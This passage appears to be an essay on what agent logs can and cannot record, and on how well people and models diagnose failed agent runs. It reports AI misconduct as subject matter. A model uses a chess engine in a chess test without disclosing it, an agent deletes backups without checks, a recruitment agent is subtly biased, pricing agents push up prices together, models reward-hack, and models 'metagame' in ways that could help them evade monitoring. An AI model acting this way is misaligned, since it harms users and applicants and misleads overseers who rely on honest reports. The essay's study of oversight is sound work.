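Other instructions have more than one reasonable reading. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", and the chess engine Stockfish was available on the same machine. The model used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answer.

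Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning". The model used the engine in only one of ten games. It won that game and lost the other nine. Hoang had tried 41 changes to the prompt to find the few that worked best, but these ten games were fresh runs.

A log of the original 20 games would contain every call to the engine. Filling in a `permitted` field would also require deciding whether those calls broke the rules. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count such calls as part of its ability, but concedes that a chess test implies choosing one's own moves. The commenter Brendan Long replied that users need to know, before they ask, that an AI system will do what they intend, and that they cannot try every phrasing. Hoang and Long agree about what the model did, so the log would not settle their disagreement.

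Software can check whether an action was allowed when the rule refers only to recorded quantities. Investigators could compare the Saab 340B's recorded lever positions with its flight manual, and an online shop can check that no refund exceeded £100. But a rule against destructive commands depends on an action's consequences, and "unless explicitly asked" depends on what a request means, and a logger can't record either as a value.

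### What the agent did not do

The agent in the backup example did not list the files before deleting them, look for a second copy or ask the employee. It also did not compress the files, wait until the weekend or buy a larger disk. An investigator could keep adding to this list but could not tell from the log which omissions mattered.

A `checks_skipped` field would not help much if the agent filled it in, because the agent could list only the checks it had thought of, and the dangerous omissions are often ones it had not. An omission also does not usually produce an event of its own. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that a conventional program throws an exception where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently and go on to a wrong or unsafe result.

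A log can record an omission once someone has required a particular check. If the company had required agents to confirm that another copy existed before deleting a backup, the log could have a field for that confirmation, and an empty field would indicate a skipped check. But the field would cover only that check, and someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

Researchers who study failed runs use the same idea of duty. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a fact, which a second component fails to catch two steps later. If the second component was explicitly assigned to check facts, the paper attributes the failure to the missed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. Two runs with identical steps could therefore have different points of failure, depending on the job the designers gave the second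 component.

People who label failed runs sometimes record what the agent left out. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, annotators found the step where each run went wrong and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They could do this because they knew the task and how the run had ended, whereas a logger has to write each entry before the outcome is known.

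### Harm spread over many runs

Suppose a recruitment agent ranks the applicants for one job in each run. It tends to place people with a career break slightly below otherwise equal candidates, and gives a plausible reason every time. After 2,000 runs, parents who took leave have had far fewer interviews than they should. A reviewer reading any single record would see an ordinary ranking, and a `harmful` field might correctly contain "no" in most records, because one small difference in rank seldom changes who gets an interview.

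A field for career breaks would let an analyst compare applicants with and without them, but someone would first have to think of adding it. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics of applicants give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An analyst who tested all of these, and each characteristic alone, would make 1,350 comparisons. Even if the agent were perfectly fair, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag nearly 70 of them.

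The evidence may also be split across logs that no single investigator can read. If two shops' pricing agents each follow the other's increases, their customers pay more, but each shop's log shows only an agent responding to a competitor's price. A shared trace identifier would not connect the two logs, because neither agent called the other.

The same difficulty can arise within one long run. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared six systems that reconstruct the causes of an agent's failure as a graph of linked errors. All six scored zero on 19 traces. For 15 of these, the correct graph was empty. The other four were long web research tasks, in which the failure often came from how the agent combined evidence over many steps, not from a single identifiable error. Four cases are too few to show how common this is, but an `error` field on each step would not have described them well.

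### Actions nobody has named yet

Searching a log for a catch-all value, such as OpenInference's `UNKNOWN`, returns everything that developers could not classify, with harmless and dangerous novelties mixed together. The search would also miss many new kinds of action, because an agent that did something unprecedented through a shell would produce a normal tool-call entry.

People usually name new kinds of model reasoning after observing them. OpenAI introduced the term "metagaming" after noticing an increase, across alignment tests, capability tests and games, in reasoning that looks outside the task's scenario to consider how someone will score or oversee the model's work. Such reasoning is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. An engineer listing types of reasoning beforehand would probably have left it out.

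The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes another vocabulary, which lists 14 ways that groups of agents fail and covers more than 1,600 traces. Lists like this are useful for sorting later failures, but Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRAJDEBUG* that diagnostic methods with preset error categories miss errors outside those categories.

### How well people and models diagnose failures

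When no field contains the answer, a person or model has to read the record and judge. Researchers have tested how well people and models do this, mostly by asking them which step caused a run to fail.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive step using a run that never took place. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a run τ, let τ′ be the run that would result if a correct action replaced the one at step t and the later steps proceeded correctly. Step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

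Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they conferred. The most accurate automated method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set a broader task. They collected 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, and annotators marked 841 errors in them. Models had to identify both the category and the location of the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

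Those were models from early 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. Chen and colleagues compared full traces with traces that contained only the agents' outputs, and Qi and colleagues added longer runs.

| Study | Failed runs | Reader | Exact step found |
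|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Best of three methods | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 runs, outputs only | A model that searches the trace | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same runs, full traces | A model that searches the trace | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full traces, with the option to re-run | A model that tests its suspicions | 33% |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 service runs, 29 steps on average | Seven models | 41.5% to 52.5% |
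| Qi and colleagues | 86 coding runs, 120 steps on average | Seven models | 7% to 17% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short Who&When runs, 9 steps on average | Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Longer Who&When runs, 29 steps on average | Claude Opus 5 | 36% |

The studies used different runs and gave the readers different help. Chen and colleagues, for instance, told the model the correct answer to the task, and without that answer the score on full traces fell from 30% to 26%. Each transcript in the long Who&When set is worth about 3.6 percentage points, so small gaps between the newest models mean little. Still, newer models do clearly better than those of 2025, and long runs remain much harder than short ones.

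Chen and colleagues' comparison separates the effect of missing information from the difficulty of reading a log. Adding the inputs and the system's configuration nearly doubled the share of steps the model found, but it was still wrong roughly 70% of the time.

One difficulty is that failed runs contain many mistakes that do not matter. Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 errors per run in a sample of 50. The agents later repaired 62% of the noncritical errors, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed. Their method tracks whether the agent corrected each error and whether the error affected the outcome. It found the critical step in 24% of the long coding runs, compared with 17% for the best of the seven models working without it.

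A model's internal activations may also contain information that its output leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read those activations, to identify the failing step in a run. With a small open model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with at most 14.3% for prompting the same model. A probe is closer to a sensor than a `reason` field is. But the researchers had to train it on runs in which people had already labelled the failing step, and a probe for an agent's purpose would need runs whose purpose somebody already knew.

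People agree with one another more often than models agree with people, though they agree less on long and technical runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, Qi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.91 on the service runs and 0.67 on the coding runs. Chen and colleagues report 0.64 for the failing step. Annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, reached 0.78. *CUADebug* gave annotators screenshots, recordings and the agent's reasoning in one place, and they chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing their differences.

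Some disagreement about what caused a failure comes from defining the cause differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the origin of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, and warns that this may differ from the decisive step in Who&When. In the backup example, the origin might be the step where the agent decided that big, old files were safe to delete. If a second agent was responsible for reviewing scripts and approved this one, Chen and colleagues' rule would put the failure at the review. Either answer would be correct in a `cause_of_failure` field.

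Rerunning the task with one step corrected can test a diagnosis. *TrajAudit* uses this test and notes that a successful second run supports the diagnosis but does not prove that the step was the only cause. To run the same test for PocketOS, an investigator would first have to rebuild its systems as they were on 24 April.

### Classifying stored transcripts afterwards

An operator who keeps full transcripts may still be able to recover information that the log had no field for. A model can read the transcripts later and apply categories that nobody had thought of when the agent ran. For example, someone with last year's transcripts could search them for metagaming today.

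In this respect a stored transcript is better than a parameter list. The NTSB could ask for rudder pedal positions to be recorded on future flights, but no analysis could recover them from the recorder of United flight 585. An agent's operator can define a new category in November and count how often it occurred in transcripts from March.

There is good evidence that models can do this kind of reading. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, describes how GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. The step-finding benchmarks are also harder than what many investigators need to do. In the longer Who&When runs, Opus 5 found the exact step 36% of the time but named the responsible agent 82% of the time. Determining whether a run deleted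 a database at all should be easier still.

An imperfect diagnosis can be useful too. Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failed runs and let it try again, which raised its average success rate from 78% to 89%. Feedback from a plain prompt raised the rate to 87%, so most of the gain did not depend on their method. Some of it may have come from the second attempt alone.

Later classification depends on what the operator kept. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Classification depends just as much on context from outside the run. In the backup example, the storage provider might have erased its record of the lapsed account by the time anyone asked for it.

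It also depends on the category leaving a trace in the text. By the end of Google's affected training run, a model that searched only the reasoning for admissions of hacking would have missed more than a third of the hacks. To catch those, it would have had to examine the solutions as well. An agent's purpose may leave nothing comparable to examine, because the same command can serve an honest or a dishonest aim.

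Models often disagree about a transcript. In *ReCast* (2026), for each of 1,496 failures, three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose the step at its root. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 cases, or 51%, and split two to one in 346. The researchers sent the remaining 384, about a quarter, to people for review. Agreement doesn't prove an answer correct, since models with similar training may make the same mistake.

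Rare actions are the hardest to find this way. Suppose a company searches 100,000 stored runs for something that happened in 20 of them, using a model that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The search would return 18 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If each took as long to check as a failure in Who&When, people would need more than 450 hours to sort them. The two cases the model missed would be among the roughly 99,000 runs nobody read.
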